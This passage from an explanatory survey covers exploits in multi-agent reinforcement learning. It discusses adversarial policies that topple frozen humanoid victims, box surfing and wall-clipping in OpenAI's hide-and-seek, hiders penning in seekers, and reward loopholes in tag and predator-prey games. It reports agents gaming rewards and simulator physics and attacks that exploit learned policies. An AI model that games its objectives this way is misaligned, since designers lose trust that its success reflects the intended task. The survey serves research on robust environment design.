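| Walking humanoid | 179 | 139 | 116 | 103 | 95 |

Although the wrestler had never encountered wind, it lasted about twice as long as the walker in the weakest gusts. In the strongest, both fell within the first few gusts. Being shoved by opponents probably taught the wrestler to keep its balance, but the comparison slightly favors it. The walker had learned to move forward, and a body in mid-stride is easier to tip over than one that has learned to hold its ground. Comparing the wrestler with a humanoid trained only to stand would have been a harder test.

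### An opponent that wins lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained new opponents to beat the policies that Bansal and colleagues had released, much as Littman had trained challengers against his frozen players. The attacker controls only the opponent's body. It can't tamper with the victim's observations or look inside its network, but it can play against the victim any number of times. The victim no longer learns, like a robot whose maker has finished training it.

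With the victim's policy frozen, the victim is a fixed part of the attacker's environment, so only the attacker has to learn. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm also used to train the victims. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, compared with 680 million to 1.36 billion for the victims. The attacker received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

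Gleave and colleagues give these win rates against the median victim in each humanoid game, next to those of an ordinary opponent trained by self-play:

| Game | Attacker plays as | Ordinary opponent wins | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | Goalkeeper | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo | Wrestler | 71% | 63% |

The attacking blocker and goalkeeper drop to the ground and thrash about in contorted positions. They never stand up or touch the victim, and the runner falls over by itself. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a re-implementation of the attack, produced a blocker that won 71% of its games this way.

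A sumo wrestler can't do this because it loses as soon as it falls, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less often than the best ordinary opponents did.

The original rewards may help to explain why self-play had not already produced the writhing blocker. In the original training, a blocker that stopped the runner from the ground earned 0 instead of 1,000, and early on the exploration reward also penalised it for being down. These rewards encouraged blockers to stay on their feet, so runners had little chance to practise against one that had learned to block from the ground. Gleave and colleagues instead counted every game in which the runner failed to arrive as a win for the blocker. The change of scoring also matters in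 Sumo, where Bansal and colleagues treated a bout as a draw if a wrestler fell without being touched, while Gleave and colleagues treated it as a defeat.

### Hiding the attacker from its victim

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would have thrown the runner off, using a limp body that exerted no force and one that moved at random. In You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, these opponents won less than 1% of games. In Kick and Defend they won 30 to 50%, presumably because a kicker can miss an undefended goal. This suggests that a body lying on the floor has to move in the right way to upset a runner.

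In the masking test, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a constant, so the opponent always appeared to be standing near where it had started. The runner's policy was otherwise unchanged. The table shows how often the runner lost.

| Runner | Lost to the ordinary blocker | Lost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
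| Masked | 78% | 1% |

Masking handicaps the runner against an ordinary blocker, as one would expect, but makes it almost unbeatable for the attacker. (The results also form a cycle of strength, since the attacker beats the runner, the masked runner beats the attacker and the ordinary blocker beats the masked runner.)

The masking result rules out a physics exploit as the main cause. Masking changes only the part of the runner's input that describes the attacker, and leaves the engine, the runner's body and the attacker's policy the same. If the attacker had been exploiting a fault in the contact forces, hiding the attacker from the runner would not have helped the runner, and the two bodies never touch anyway.

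The fault lies in the runner's trained network, which turns all its observations, including the opponent's joint positions, into motor commands. Self-play had tested it only against the poses that its training partners happened to adopt. The attacker searched for other poses and found some that made the runner move its legs wrongly. Gleave and colleagues recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and fitted a statistical model to the patterns that normal opponents produced. Attackers produced the least typical patterns, slightly less typical than those caused by random movement.

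The runner lacked experience of enough different opponents. It was pursuing the right goal under rules it had practised, in a simulator that computed the movements as usual, so none of the three gaps between reward, winning, intended game and real physics describes this failure very well. It is also not obvious that the attacker is gaming anything, since its designers wanted it to find weaknesses and it did.

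Attackers did much worse against ants than against humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having fewer quantities to vary in the victim's observations, 15 for an ant's joints compared with 24 for a humanoid's. This is plausible, and image classifiers show a similar pattern. But an ant also stands on four legs, so it may be just as easy to confuse but harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

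### Retraining and its limits

Gleave and colleagues tried to defend the victim, the runner in You Shall Not Pass, by training it further against its attacker, and the attacker's win rate fell to around 10%. A runner that trained only against the attacker lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. When its games were split evenly between the two opponents, the runner kept most of that skill, although the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

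They then trained a new attacker against a retrained runner. It won 88% of its games against that runner and 76% against the original, which it had not trained against. It had to win differently, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, takes this as a sign of real progress, because the retrained runner no longer fell over at the sight of its opponent. That seems right, since tripping is a more ordinary way to win than writhing at a distance and would work on people, although the retrained runner still lost most of its games.

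More rounds of retraining may not stop new attackers from winning. Researchers have pushed this defence furthest in Go, a board game with no simulated bodies. In *Iterated adversarial training*, a Go program and its attacker took turns training for nine rounds. A newly trained attacker could still beat the final program in 81% of games. The figure fell to 4% when the program searched eight times as many positions before each move, an option that a running humanoid doesn't have.

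It helps to be exact about what such attacks measure. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of contests between robots, uses the standard idea of the *value* of a zero-sum game, V*, which is the expected payoff that a player can guarantee against every opponent by playing an equilibrium policy. The *exploitability* of a policy π is the gap between this value and the policy's payoff against its worst opponent:

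exploitability(π) = V* − min over opponents of V(π, opponent)

An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. The runner won 53% of its games against its training partner but only 14% against the attacker, so the runner and its partner cannot have been at an equilibrium, even though they looked evenly matched. The runner's worst case may be lower than 14%, because a better attacker might reduce its win rate further. For the same reason, a failed attack would have been only weak evidence that the runner had no weakness.

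*Turning Safety into Competence* studies games in which a robot loses immediately if it enters a failure state. It trains the robot with a safety filter, which overrides actions that would lead to failure. This approach looks promising for Gleave's runner, which lost by falling over with no opponent near it. A filter that kept the runner upright would have prevented such losses, provided the filter did not depend on the observations the attacker was manipulating.

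Training against an attacker can also go wrong when the attacker is too weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoids to keep moving under attack, warns that an attacker may stop improving if its reward is the negative of the victim's. The victim then learns to resist only weak attacks. The paper proposes separately rewarding the attacker for causing safety failures, as well as for lowering the victim's score.

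Outside zero-sum games, an attacker that plays a teammate and earns reward when the team does badly can just fail to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls this self-sabotage. If no policy can do well with such a partner, the victim has nothing to learn from it. The method that exposed the runner therefore doesn't carry over directly to team games such as football.

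### Bodies that change and teams of two

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *CompetEvo*, returned to Sims's idea of letting bodies adapt along with tactics. They call this the first attempt to evolve bodies in adversarial games, although Sims had done it thirty years earlier. Their agents are four-legged ants, six-legged bugs and eight-legged spiders. Five numbers describe each leg: the length and thickness of its upper and lower parts, and its distance from the torso. At the start of each game, one part of the policy sets these numbers, and another part controls the resulting body. Both parts learn by reinforcement from the same games, which are versions of Run to Goal and Sumo.

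Agents with evolved legs won far more often than agents with the original ones in all six combinations of species and game. Sumo agents mostly grew thick lower legs, though some sumo spiders grew two or three long legs that propped them up like a tripod. In Run to Goal, agents grew heavy front legs and used them to throw themselves forward. Thicker limbs are also stronger in this simulation, so the evolved agents had more powerful bodies, and their higher win rates do not necessarily mean better tactics. The link between size and strength became part of the specification, along with the cap on limb size that Huang and colleagues set so that the agents would fit in the arena.

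The stronger body did not always win. In Run to Goal, the small ant with its original legs beat the evolved bug by crawling underneath it, lifting it off the ground and carrying it to the goal.

Spiders could also learn to jump over their opponent in Run to Goal and avoid a fight. This satisfied the rule, which was to reach the line behind the opponent, but Huang and colleagues wanted physical confrontation. They added a warm-up of about 100 rounds that guided the agents to move forward close to the ground, so that the two would meet before either had discovered the jump. Jumping is still legal and still wins, so a longer or more varied training run could find it again.

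*Learning cooperative behaviours in adversarial multi-agent systems* (Wang, Das and Millard, 2023) describes TripleSumo, a simulation in which two weaker wrestlers face a stronger one on a square arena. All three have four legs and are the same size, but the lone wrestler, Spider, has a control range of ±0.22, compared with ±0.20 for Ant and ±0.18 for Bug. Bug joined after Ant and Spider had trained, and only Bug learned from then on. It received 500 for a team win and −400 for a defeat, plus smaller rewards at each step when it or Ant moved towards Spider and when Spider retreated. It was penalised for standing still.

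Wang and colleagues counted a win as 1, a defeat as −1 and an unfinished bout as 0. The team's average score started below zero and rose during training, and in 20,000 test bouts it stayed between 0.15 and 0.47. The researchers conclude that Bug learned to cooperate, but the result shows only that it learned to be useful. Bug and Ant together had about 1.7 times Spider's strength, so Bug might have helped just by charging at Spider and ignoring Ant. A comparison with a Bug that couldn't see Ant would have tested this. Having a partner also carried some risk, because the team lost if either member went over the edge, and a clumsy partner would have given Spider a second target.

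### Boxing robots

Newer work has moved from sumo to boxing. In *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026), a simulated fighter earns a reward when its hand or foot comes within 0.3 metres of the opponent's head or torso and the contact force exceeds a threshold. The reward increases with the force. Taken by itself, this scheme rewards hitting rather than winning, so two fighters could both do well by hitting each other. It also relies on the force reported by the physics engine, which can be far too large when bodies overlap.

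In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained boxing policies in simulation and ran them on real Unitree G1 humanoids. When the policies controlled all 29 joints directly, self-play broke down because the robots kept losing their balance before any tactics could develop. Yin and colleagues therefore recorded professional boxers, obtaining about 30 minutes of strikes, defensive moves and footwork, including mirror images. They used these recordings to train a decoder network that turns short codes into similar joint movements, so the boxing policy chooses only the codes. The policy first trains against a stationary opponent, then by self-play against a mixture of past strategies. The resulting policies fell far less and won more bouts than policies that controlled the joints directly.

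Restricting the movements also restricts the opponents a boxer meets in training. Yin and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, their self-play approaches an equilibrium, but only among the movements the decoder can produce. Nobody in the recordings thrashed about on the floor like Gleave's blocker, so a boxer trained this way would probably never have practised against that tactic. A human opponent, or a robot with a different controller, could still use it.

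## Hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek among boxes, ramps and walls in MuJoCo. The agents had much simpler bodies than the sumo wrestlers and goalkeepers, but many more objects to move. Over several hundred million games, they learned to build forts, to break into them and to stop one another from doing either. They also found ways to win that the researchers did not know their simulation allowed.

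### A reward for staying out of sight

Each team has one to three players. The arena holds two ramps and three to nine boxes, at least three of them elongated. The layout of walls and rooms changes from game to game. The agents are spheres. At each step, an agent can apply a horizontal force to itself, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees whatever lies in a 135-degree cone in front of it, unless something blocks the view. It also has 30 range sensors that measure the distance to its surroundings.

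A game lasts 240 steps. The first 40%, or 96 steps, are a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot act and no agent receives a reward. At each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives 1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker receives the opposite reward. These are team rewards, so one visible hider lowers its teammates' reward as much as its own. Agents receive nothing for moving a box or, unlike in tag, for touching an opponent.

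Agents receive −10 for every step they spend too far outside an 18-metre square. This outweighs anything a hider could gain by leaving, since staying hidden is worth only 2 points a step more than standing in view. A one-time penalty of 10 would have been too small, because a hider that left and stayed out of sight for more than five extra steps would still have gained overall.

Hiders have to start building a fort as many as 96 steps before they earn their first point. Baker and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.998, so a point 96 steps away still counts for about 0.83 of an immediate point. All the agents shared one policy, which learned through self-play with PPO, the algorithm also used to train the sumo wrestlers.

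### From running away to locking every box

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began using the preparation phase to push boxes together or against walls and lock them in place. A seeker can walk around a single box, but it cannot see into a closed fort or unlock the boxes. A team that stays inside for the whole game earns 144 points per player, while a team in constant view loses 144 per player.

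The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to drag a ramp to the fort, run up it and drop inside. A seeker that does this with 100 steps left gains 100 points over those steps instead of losing 100. After only 10 million more games, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena, far from where they would build, and lock them there.

Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, and for about 270 million more games nothing qualitatively new appeared. Then, at about 380 million games in total, the seekers started bringing a box to one of the locked ramps. The boxes were too tall to climb from the floor, but a seeker could climb the ramp and step onto the box. It then grabbed the box underneath it, rode it across the arena to the fort and jumped in. The researchers called this box surfing. The height also let a surfing seeker look over walls, according to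 Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. In response, after 458 million games, the hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

That defence was only partly successful. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered it, probably because a team of one or two often runs out of time to lock up to nine boxes. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. This is evidence that hiders divide the work, as Baker and colleagues argue, but the increase is small for a team three times as large. That may be partly because some games have few boxes, and a lone hider could already lock most of them.

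Each tactic counters the one before it, which makes this one of the clearest examples of an autocurriculum. The tactics also depended on small details of the rules. In a simpler version of the game, with one fixed room in a corner of the arena, agents could not lock ramps, so the hiders pulled the ramp into the room with them before blocking the doors with boxes.

### A push that needs no floor

Agents were rewarded only for hiding or seeking successfully. They received no bonuses for intermediate steps, so they had none to collect repeatedly. All of their exploits came from missing rules or the simulated physics.

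Box surfing depends on how the agents move. A person who stands on a crate and tries to push it along has to push against the crate with their feet. The force on the person and the force on the crate are equal and opposite, so the pair goes nowhere. To travel, they need something outside the pair to push against, usually the ground. The hide-and-seek agents had no such limit. Their move action applied a force F to their own body whether or not it was touching the floor, and nothing received an equal push in the other direction. An agent of mass m that held on to a box of mass M therefore accelerated along with it at

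a = (F − friction between box and floor) / (m + M)

as if it were wearing a small rocket.

OpenAI's blog post on the project attributes surfing to the agents' actuation mechanism. Dharna and colleagues quote that post but also describe surfing as a bug in the physics simulator, which fits the mechanics less well. The designers had chosen the force, and the engine correctly computed how a sphere with a thruster would move while holding a box. A shorter time step or a more accurate contact model would not have made surfing harder.

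Box surfing is still a physics exploit, because no ordinary walking or rolling body could do it. But the fault was in the design of the agents' bodies, so the fix belongs there too. The force that moves an agent would also have to push whatever it stands on in the opposite direction. Letting agents push only when they are touching something would not be enough, since a surfing agent is touching the box. Forbidding agents to grab a box from on top would work, but only against this one trick.

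OpenAI did neither for the published results. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing and found it exciting. The paper counts surfing as the fifth of six stages of emergent strategy, and its closing discussion lists it among the unwanted behaviours that better environments should prevent. Both descriptions are reasonable, since surfing was useless as a guide to what a robot could do with a box but was good evidence that competition was still producing new strategies after 380 million games.

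### The hider that kept running

In an arena without a boundary, a hider could pick up a box, hold it between itself and the seekers, and run. One box is enough to block their view in open space because every seeker is on the same side of the hider, whereas inside a room a seeker can get around the box. The hider also has a 96-step head start. Even if the box slows it down, the seekers have only 144 steps to catch up and overtake it.

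Accounts differ on how common this was. Dharna and colleagues write that in the first builds of the game the hiders grabbed a wall, ran backwards with it forever and "would always win". OpenAI wrote in a video caption, which Packt Hub reproduced, that hiders learn the behaviour "in rare cases" when there is no explicit penalty for leaving the play area.

Both statements can be true if "rare" refers to how often training led to the tactic and "always" refers to what happened once it had. The tactic was also more common in some versions of the game than in others. Even in the finished environment, Baker and colleagues found that hiders typically settled on running away behind a box in tests with one player on each side and no walls. An early build that was just as bare might well have produced the tactic regularly.

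OpenAI's wording is the better guide to how often this happened, because OpenAI ran the experiments. Dharna and colleagues relied on the same blog post and on their co-author Jeff Clune, who had commented on the original paper. The "wall" in their version may be one of the elongated boxes. They also report that the designers put up outer walls in addition to introducing the penalty, a detail missing from OpenAI's caption.

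Running away is an example of the rules gap. The hiders earned their reward by staying out of sight, and the simulated physics worked normally, but nobody had yet programmed a rule against leaving the play area.

### Ramps pushed through walls

The hiders could remove a ramp from the arena by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, which forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach, as Dharna and colleagues describe. Inverse, which interviewed Baker in 2019, also reported that ramps went through the outside walls at certain angles. Removing a ramp is better for the hiders than locking it, because a seeker can still use a locked ramp to climb onto a box.

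In this case the simulator was at fault. MuJoCo's contacts are soft, so an agent may be able to press a ramp so deep into a thin wall that the shortest way to separate them is through the far side. The contact force would then push the ramp out of the arena. None of the accounts gives this much detail, but objects commonly escape this way in physics engines, and it would explain why the angle mattered. Thicker walls or shorter time steps make such escapes less likely. Designers can also penalise the result instead of changing the physics. In the version with one fixed room, agents lost reward if they took an object outside.

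The seekers had a trick of their own with ramps. If they ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, they could launch themselves upwards, according to the caption that Packt Hub reproduced. This may have been partly legitimate, because a ramp does turn forward speed into height. A body that arrives at speed v and coasts can rise by at most

h = v² / 2g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 3 metres a second that is about 46 centimetres. The agents could also go on pushing while they were on the slope, which adds some energy. If a seeker rose further than its speed and its push could account for, the extra energy must have come from the engine, perhaps from the large repulsive forces that arise when agent, ramp and wall overlap. OpenAI classed the trick as exploitation but published no heights, so the size of any error is unknown.

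### Guarding food by walling in the seekers

Baker and colleagues also added food to some games, mainly to see whether they could influence where the hiders built. In one variant, the hiders could eat a pellet in the middle of an open arena, but only while the whole team was hidden. Each time a hider ate the pellet, a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. To eat reliably, the hiders had to build a fort around the entire square, and whether they learned to do so depended on the square's size. When its sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, they learned within 15 billion samples of experience, and when they were a fifth as long, the hiders needed 45 billion. At a quarter, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

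The food-protection game involved no hiding. Fifty food pellets were scattered over a central square with sides two-thirds as long as the arena's. Each pellet a seeker collected gave both seekers 3 points and took 3 points from each of the three hiders. The hiders had seven elongated boxes and 100 steps to prepare. They could not move during the last 60 of the game's 200 steps, so whatever they had built had to protect the food without their help. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible.

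The hiders never built that fort. After about 70 billion samples, they learned to use the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance. Once the seekers were in place, the third quickly closed the trap with a box, leaving its teammates room to get out. The hiders also learned to use two boxes to make the trap more secure.

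The geometry explains much of this. A fort around all the food pellets needs four long sides, while a pen in the corner uses the arena walls for two of its sides and only has to hold two agents. The pen also protects every pellet, whereas a fort that is too small leaves some outside.

The hiders were rewarded for keeping seekers away from food, and the pen did this completely, so the reward matched winning. The trick also doesn't require any error in the physics. The designers had stopped the seekers from acting during the preparation phase, but the seekers' bodies could still slide when pushed. Among children, shutting the seeker in a cupboard during the count would end the game. The designers could have enforced the same convention against confining the seeker by fixing the seekers to the floor.

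The hiders in this game also received −1 for being too close to the outer wall once the preparation phase was over. The designers meant this to keep them near the food. They varied the penalty to see what would happen:

| Penalty for hiders near the wall | Samples needed | What the hiders did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion | Trapped the seekers, with one hider staying inside the pen |
| After the preparation phase only | 70 billion | Trapped the seekers and got out before the phase ended |
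| Throughout the game | 140 billion | Stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers to the corner with a long box |

With the penalty, the hiders learned the tactic more slowly and carried it out differently, but the seekers still ended up in the corner every time. This was because the penalty discouraged hiders from standing in a particular place, and the tactic did not depend on where they stood. Under the strictest penalty, the hiders learned to use a box as a pole, arguably a more sophisticated use of tools than the one the designers had hoped for.

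Baker and colleagues report nothing similar in the main game, which is a little surprising because the seekers are just as helpless there for the first 96 steps. Walls and rooms may have made the seekers harder to push to a suitable corner, and an ordinary fort already gave the hiders most of the available reward.

### Conditions for reaching all six stages

The six stages did not appear in every version of the game. Baker and colleagues removed sources of variety from the training games while keeping the amount of data per update the same:

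| Players per side | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

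"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" concludes that variety helps new tactics emerge, but the table only partly supports this. With walls present, fixing the number of players and the boxes did not change the number of stages. The number fell sharply when the walls were removed, but removing them does more than reduce variety. A hider needs fewer boxes to build a fort against an existing wall, so without walls the second stage is harder to reach, and the later stages all depend on it. An arena with walls that never changed would have separated the two effects.

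The table also suggests that domain randomisation only discourages a policy from exploiting features that vary. The agents trained on the most varied layouts were among those that discovered surfing. Randomising the layout could not prevent this, because the rule that let agents push themselves in mid-air was the same in every layout.

Batch size also affected whether the agents learned ramp defence. In the standard set-up, each policy update used 64,000 short stretches of play, and the agents needed 132.3 million games and 34 hours of computing to reach that stage. (The lower figure of 110 million comes from the paper's account of the main experiment.) Halving the batch size made little difference to the number of games needed. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents did not reach ramp defence in the games allotted to them.

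A change to the *value function*, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come, had a similar effect. The learning algorithm rates actions by whether things turn out better or worse than this estimate. In the standard set-up, the value function received information about the whole arena during training, while the policy received only what the agent could see. When the researchers restricted the value function to the agent's view as well, with the same computing budget, the agents never progressed beyond using ramps. A plausible reason is that a hider in a closed fort cannot see whether a seeker is approaching with a ramp, so an estimate based on its view alone will often be wrong, which makes it harder to tell which actions helped.

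Smaller design choices, such as giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock or changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, could also greatly increase the number of games the agents needed.

This makes the absence of an exploit hard to interpret. A laboratory with a quarter of the computing power would have seen forts, ramps and ramp defence, and might have concluded that its environment was sound. At the pace of the standard set-up, surfing appeared nearly three days after ramp defence, with no new tactic in between. Baker told Inverse that the whole experiment took five days, with around 4,000 games running in parallel.

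### How far the skills carried over

Building a fort suggests a general ability to plan and handle objects. Baker and colleagues tested this with five single-agent tasks that used the same kinds of objects and controls. They compared agents that had first trained on hide-and-seek, agents that started from scratch, and agents that had first trained on *count-based exploration*, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely visited. In the counting test, the researchers kept each agent's policy fixed and trained only a small network to read the answer from its memory. In the other four tasks, the agents themselves trained on the new task.

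| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agent |
|---|---|
| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went left or right behind a wall | Slightly worse than the count-based agent |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as the agent from scratch, but slower to learn |

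The last result is the most telling because these agents had built shelters in millions of games, yet that experience did not help them build one around a cylinder. OpenAI argues that the agents have the skill but cannot use it in another context without a lot of further training, because what they learned is entangled with the game. That is plausible, but hard to distinguish from the claim that the skill was narrower than it looked on video.

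The researchers also took copies of the policy from each of the six stages and trained them on the same tasks. On the task of locking a box and returning, copies from the last stage did 20% better than copies from the first, so memory and navigation seem to have improved during training. On the two building tasks, copies from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use any object, did about as well as later ones. On the counting task, copies from the first stage did best and later ones did worse.

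The agents coped better with small changes to the game. Without further training, hiders that had practised in teams of up to three still did reasonably well in teams of four to six, and extra ramps or boxes lowered their reward only gradually. The policy therefore didn't depend on particular layouts, though its skills were largely specific to hide-and-seek. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Quanta Magazine that such projects leave open whether the aim is to fit agents to one niche or to give them an animal's ability to deal with situations it has never met. The transfer results suggest that this experiment mostly fitted agents to one niche.

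Competition had one clear advantage over count-based exploration, which was that researchers did not have to specify which parts of the environment were interesting. An agent rewarded for novelty moved boxes often when the researchers counted only new box positions. When they counted everything the agent could observe, it moved boxes much less, because it could reach new situations in many other ways. The hide-and-seek agents had a reason to use boxes and ramps without such guidance, because doing so helped them against their opponents.

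### Restarting from useful positions

Hide-and-seek takes a lot of training, in large part because new tactics require long chains of actions. A seeker gets no reward for fetching a ramp unless it also places the ramp well, climbs it and gets into the fort. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, shortened these chains by starting many training games in the middle.

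A version of rock-paper-scissors shows why it can help to start training near the end of a task. The first player earns a point only by winning n rounds in a row. Against an opponent who chooses at random, this happens once in 3ⁿ attempts on average, or once in 59,049 for ten rounds, so an agent that always starts at round one almost never gets a reward. If training starts at the last round instead, the agent quickly learns what that position is worth, then learns the round before it, and so on back to the first. The number of games needed then grows in proportion to n instead of exponentially.

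In a larger game nobody knows in advance which positions are useful. Chen and colleagues store positions that the agents have visited and give each one a weight:

weight = α × (recent change in its estimated value)² + disagreement between the two players' estimates

The constant α sets the relative weight of the two terms. In a zero-sum game, one player's value estimate should be the negative of the other's, so any mismatch means at least one estimate is wrong. The agents still have something to learn from positions where the value estimates are changing or the players' estimates don't match. Training starts from these positions 70% of the time and from the normal opening otherwise, so the agents keep practising the full game.

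One study used a small version of hide-and-seek, with a single room, two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp, to test a training method that chooses where the agents start. The agents went through the first four stages, from running and chasing to ramp defence, with half as many samples as ordinary self-play needed. While the hiders were learning to build, the method mostly started them inside the room, where they could practise blocking the door. Later it more often started the seeker close to a wall it could climb.

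This small game has only those four stages, so the experiment did not test surfing. The method might well find surfing sooner in the full game, because a seeker that starts on top of a box next to a fort is only a few actions away from a reward. That would be a good reason for a designer to use the method, since exploits are easier to fix when they appear after 100 million games than after 400 million.

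### Players that already know what a ramp is

In *AgentGarten* (2026), Chi, Miao and colleagues revisited hide-and-seek with agents that had not learned it through reinforcement learning. Each player was a copy of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI. It saw the arena only as first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each side reviewed its programs and what it had seen, then wrote lessons in an initially empty *playbook* that it could consult in the next round.

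The hiders were using panels to build a shelter by round 4 (at most 20 games), and the seekers were crossing walls with a ramp by round 10 (at most 50 games). The corresponding figures in 2019 were about 25 million and 100 million games. In one game, a seeker's first leap fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

Chi and colleagues caution that these figures do not directly measure efficiency, although their abstract compares four rounds with millions. The 2019 agents began with random networks and had to discover that objects can block a view. GPT-6 Astra had already learned about walls, ramps and hiding places from human writing. Its training data probably also included accounts of the OpenAI experiment, which received wide coverage. If so, the GPT-6 Astra agents did not discover the use of forts and ramps themselves. Their achievement was to carry out these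 ideas from images alone, and the playbooks apparently helped them improve.

The game was also easier in some respects. A single hider arranged the scene and then handed control to a single seeker, so neither had to coordinate with a teammate or react to a moving opponent. Chi and colleagues report shelters and ramp crossings, but no ramp defence, box surfing or surf defence. Their evidence comes from one recorded run, and they don't say whether agents in their version could still push themselves along without touching the ground. If agents could, a model exposed to descriptions of box surfing might have tried it in its first few games.

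## Tag and pursuit

Hiders in the previous game only had to stay out of sight, but in tag one player has to reach the other, so the designer has to decide what counts as reaching it and what happens next. Most designers reward contact, distance or time survived, often in combination, and each choice encourages a different unwanted tactic.

If a pursuer is rewarded for every touch and play continues afterwards, it can earn more by staying close and bumping the evader repeatedly. Ending the game at the first touch prevents this, but designers often then add a shaping reward for closeness to help untrained agents learn, which can lead the pursuer to follow the evader without catching it. Suppose a pursuer earns 0.1 for each step within a metre of the evader and 5 for a catch that ends the game. With 100 steps left, it earns 10 by trailing the evader until the end but only 5 by catching it immediately.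 Penalizing distance works better because a catch ends the penalties. Rewarding decreases in distance and penalizing increases also works better, and is similar to potential-based shaping.

An evader that earns reward for each step it survives has no reason to stay nearby. In an open world it can run off the map, as the hiders did behind a box. It also benefits if the pursuer crashes.

### The predator-prey game

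*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) used a simple chase that many researchers have since adopted as a test. Slow predators pursue a faster prey around obstacles on a flat plane, and each collision rewards the predators and penalises the prey. In the version maintained by PettingZoo, a public library of multi-agent games, three predators chase one prey for 25 steps by default. Every predator gains 10 per collision, and the prey loses 10.

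The code checks for contact at every step, and the prey stays in the game after a touch, as *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. A predator that keeps touching the prey therefore collects a reward of 10 at each step.

To keep the prey from running away, the code charges it at each step for each of its two coordinates. If x is the coordinate's distance from the centre line, the charge is

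- 0 if x is below 0.9
- 10(x − 0.9) if x is between 0.9 and 1
- e^(2x − 2), up to a maximum of 10, if x is 1 or more

The code also contains a distance reward, which is off by default. It lowers the predators' reward by 0.1 times each predator's distance from the nearest prey, and raises the prey's reward by 0.1 times its distance from each predator.

In the following made-up episode, one predator and one prey move along a line through the centre. They touch when their centres are less than 0.125 apart.

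| Step | Predator at | Prey at | Predator, contact only | Prey, contact only | Predator, with distance | Prey, with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 10 | −10 | 9.99 | −9.99 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 10 | −10.20 | 9.99 | −10.19 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0 | −1.11 | −0.02 | −1.09 |
| Total | | | 20 | −21.31 | 19.91 | −21.22 |

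The predator earns as much for staying in contact at step 4 as for catching the prey at step 3. If the first touch ended the game, the predator would earn 10 and have no reason to keep pushing. The distance reward changes the totals by less than half a percent. One touch is worth as much as being a full unit closer for 100 steps, or four games, so the distance reward can guide an untrained predator toward its prey without giving a skilled one a reason to follow the prey without touching it.

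The boundary penalty discourages the prey from leaving but does not prevent it. At step 5 the prey loses 1.11 for being outside, compared with 10 for being touched, so leaving is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of being touched in that step by more than about 11 percentage points. Predators receive no penalty outside and can follow. The prey's penalty reaches its maximum at about 2.15, beyond which running further along the same line does not increase it. A version of the penalty in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2018) has no maximum.

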